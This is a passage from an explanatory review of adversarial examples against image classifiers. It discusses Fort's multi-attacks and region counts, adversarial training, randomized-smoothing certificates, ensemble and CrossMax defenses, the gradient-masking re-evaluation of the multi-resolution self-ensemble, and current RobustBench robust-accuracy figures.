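| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

Even the tenth-best direction, at a length of 0.25, fooled the ordinary network on about nine images in ten. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, but for eight of the ten original classes it also increased the variety of wrong classes that the search reached. Since the network that was harder to fool had a wider mix of classes around its images, a large number of neighbouring classes is evidently not the cause of vulnerability.

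These measurements support the idea that adversarial examples fill large, continuous areas around an image. They do not support the figure of 10^100, because they count directions, and many directions can lead into the same region. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a boundary is flat and the attacker's size limit is k times the distance to it, up to k² orthogonal directions can reach it. At seven times the distance, up to 49 orthogonal directions can cross the same boundary into the same region.

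But a flat boundary cannot explain the 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found. Their search starts with the shortest route to the boundary, which is perpendicular to it. Any direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The real boundaries must be curved or have several parts. Curvature alone would be enough, because a sphere centred on the image is equally close in every direction and separates only two regions. Paiton and colleagues found curvature at every boundary point they measured, but they did not test whether the wrong-class areas in different directions connect near the image, which counting regions would require.

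### From counting regions to measuring their extent

In a later paper, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the dimension of a set of images rather than counting regions. The set contains the images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample from it, they start from random noise, adjust it until the network reaches that confidence, and repeat this many times. They then calculate the number of directions in which these images vary substantially.

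For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the answer was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For an ImageNet ResNet50, it was over 130,000 of 150,528, compared with about 20. For the most attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of pixel space that every image is close to every class.

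This measure cannot show how many pieces a class has, since small pockets scattered evenly through pixel space would also vary in nearly every direction. But the explanation does not need many pieces. Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a single ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in CIFAR-10's pixel space to show how dimension affects distance. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. In this model, a class comes close to every image even though it is one connected region.

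## What do multi-attacks imply for defending image classifiers?

Multi-attacks are a problem mainly for defenses that try to correct a classifier one input at a time. Fort argues from his region count that if about 10^100 images around a photograph look almost the same to a person but receive very different labels, nobody can add them all to the training set with the correct labels. He says this approach could work only if each correction also fixed an enormous number of neighbouring images.

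### Defenses that rely on lists

Fort is right that no training set could include every perturbed version of an image, even though his experiments don't establish his count of 10^100 class regions. Under the usual limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, which allows 17 values (fewer near black or white). That gives up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, different image files, regardless of how many class regions they fall into.

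The argument applies to blocklists of known adversarial images, and to training sets that a defender extends once with a fixed stock of them. After retraining, the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the new network. The argument does not apply to defenses that never list inputs. *VanillaBench* mentions preprocessing methods, which transform a picture before the network classifies it, and detectors, which flag suspicious pictures. Adversarial training and mathematical certificates don't need a complete list either. Any of these defenses may fail for other reasons, but a large number of class regions alone doesn't make them fail.

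### Adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs the training images while the network is learning, always against its current weights. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, write the objective in a form due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

min_θ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max_x̂ L(h_θ(x̂), y), where ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and h_θ is the network with weights θ. L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. The inner maximization searches for the image x̂ within ε of x that has the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these images.

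Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates the solution with a short attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total change to keep it within the limit. Because the weights keep changing, the search keeps finding different examples.

Adversarial training uses a tiny number of examples compared with 10^100. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, describe an ImageNet model, Swin-L, that was adversarially trained for 300 passes, with three PGD steps per image. If each pass makes one perturbed copy of every training image, the network trained on about 300 versions of each. It still classified 62.3% of 1,000 separate test photographs correctly under strong attacks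 limited to 4/255. Each example must therefore have corrected the network's behaviour on a vast number of other inputs, including inputs near photographs outside the training set. Fort left open the possibility of this kind of generalization, and adversarial training achieves much of it.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since a stronger search might find errors that PGD missed. Boytsov and colleagues still call it "arguably the only reliable defense".

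### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given size limit can change an image's label. It covers every point in the ball of that radius around the image without checking each one.

Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would receive this label. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

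R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The share of copies that falls in any set of inputs can therefore change only a little, whatever the set's shape, so the bound would be the same even if the original classifier had 10^100 regions inside the ball.

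The guarantee is probabilistic because the defender estimates p from a finite sample, often about 1,000 copies. The guaranteed radius can also be too small to be useful. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74, three times the radius in this example.

Other certificates apply directly to L∞ limits. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 that is proven to classify 32.24% of test images correctly under any perturbation within 8/255. The strongest attack left 32.64% correct, so a better attack could cause errors on at most another 0.40% of the images. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network on the same leaderboard.

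### Averaging several networks

Fort's paper does test one possible defense, an ensemble, which combines several networks' predictions. He trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each had four convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. He then averaged the logits of m networks at a time:

f_ensemble(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ fⱼ(x).

He ran the attack three times for each ensemble size, using 128 images at 32 by 32 pixels and 500 steps per run. The larger the ensemble, the fewer images the attack caused to be classified as their chosen targets.

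The linear model from the previous section may explain why ensembles are harder to attack. An ensemble's gradient is the average of its members' gradients. If ten gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average is shorter by a factor of √10, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 3.2 times as long to reach the same threshold. Real networks trained on the same data have partly similar gradients, so the gain should be smaller.

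Such a factor makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Fort's experiment set no limit on the perturbation's size and always stopped after 500 steps, so a larger perturbation or a longer search might have recovered the lost images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested this more directly in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, using ordinary attacks on ten larger networks. The averaged ensemble was more robust than its members at every attack strength, but its accuracy still fell to about 0% at 8/255.

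### The multi-resolution defense

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed two changes to make ensembles harder to attack. Their classifier takes four versions of each CIFAR picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The design imitates the small, constant movements of the human eye.

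They suggest that this effectively reduces the input dimension available to the attacker. The 4×4-pixel version contains only 48 numbers, and fine patterns mostly average out when the picture shrinks. This fits Fort's finding that coarser perturbations control fewer images, and his argument about input and output dimensions in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). But the attacker can still change all 3,072 numbers, and the classifier still receives the full-resolution version.

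The other change is a rule called CrossMax, which replaces the average. An attacker can defeat an average by fooling one network so strongly that its huge logit outweighs all the others. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

1. From each network's logits, subtract that network's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any network gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median score across the networks. The class with the highest median wins.

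Suppose three networks classify a cat photograph, and the attacker has fooled only the third. Their logits for cat and house are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20). The averages are 1.7 for cat and 7.3 for house, so house wins. After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second step changes nothing, because each class already has a highest score of 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for house, so cat wins.

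The order of the subtractions matters. In a test at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both in this order, 0% with the order reversed and 4% with neither.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also applied the rule within a single network. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer left most earlier layers' predictions nearly intact. When an attacked picture of a dog was labelled a car by the full network, the middle layers still produced dog-like features. They combined the layers' predictions with CrossMax, here using the third-highest score for each class, to form a "self-ensemble".

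They measured robustness with the version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of automatic attacks, made for randomized models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the multi-resolution network alone reached 41% robust accuracy and the self-ensemble reached 53%. Three self-ensembles together reached 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, compared with the best leaderboard results they cite of 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding a little adversarial training raised their results to 78% and 51%.

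### The re-evaluation

These figures did not hold up under stronger attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking: the defense makes gradients less useful to attacks without removing the adversarial examples. They trained self-ensembles with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

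| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed on a copy that averages the layers, then applied to the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third row shows the problem with CrossMax most clearly. Perturbations computed without CrossMax worked better against the full defense than perturbations computed directly against it, because CrossMax had been hiding useful gradients. The random changes to the input also made the loss jump sharply between neighbouring points, and averaging over many draws partly smoothed it.

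To check the original evaluation, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the original claims.

Their own first version, from November 2024, also contained a serious error. It reported a robust accuracy near zero, but its attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025) describes how he found the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The researchers acknowledged it in December 2024, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

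In the same note, Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger self-ensemble that uses all 54 layers of its network, which is better than 13.8% but less than half of the original 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures with a short list of classes, and most people chose the attacker's target, such as "road" for a picture of a house. Two selected pictures are too few to establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a recognizable meaning.

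Gradient masking can make a defense look much more robust than it is. Boytsov and colleagues deliberately built a randomized ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it. Gradient masking can also distort multi-attack counts, because the search for a perturbation follows gradients. If a defense lowers the number of images that one perturbation controls, it may only have made the perturbation harder to find.

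### Robust accuracy today

Adversarial training has made substantial progress. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the ordinary network has 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has 44.04%. The leader in April 2026 was a 2024 model trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly. The best robust accuracy RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

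Swin-L's 62.3% on ImageNet was measured with a perturbation limit of 4/255, so it is not directly comparable with these results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a larger model beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was the 59.6% then at the top of the leaderboard, the new figure is about 71%.

Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* compares 30 robust ImageNet models with normally trained networks of the same design and finds that the robust models' accuracy on these images is 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

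No one appears to have published a test of multi-attacks on adversarially trained models or within the 8/255 limit, but robust accuracy can be used to estimate the maximum number of images one perturbation could control. If every target is a wrong class, a multi-attack can succeed only on images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation within that limit. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack finds such perturbations for about 26% of test images, so unless stronger attacks exist, one perturbation could control at most about 26 of 100 typical test images. The real number is probably lower, because the same perturbation would have to work on all of them and produce a particular wrong class each time. This maximum doesn't apply to an ordinary network, because an attacker can make it misclassify every image individually.

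This ceiling does not apply to larger perturbations, like those in Fort's experiments, and robust models still make striking errors on unusual inputs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched individual people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.
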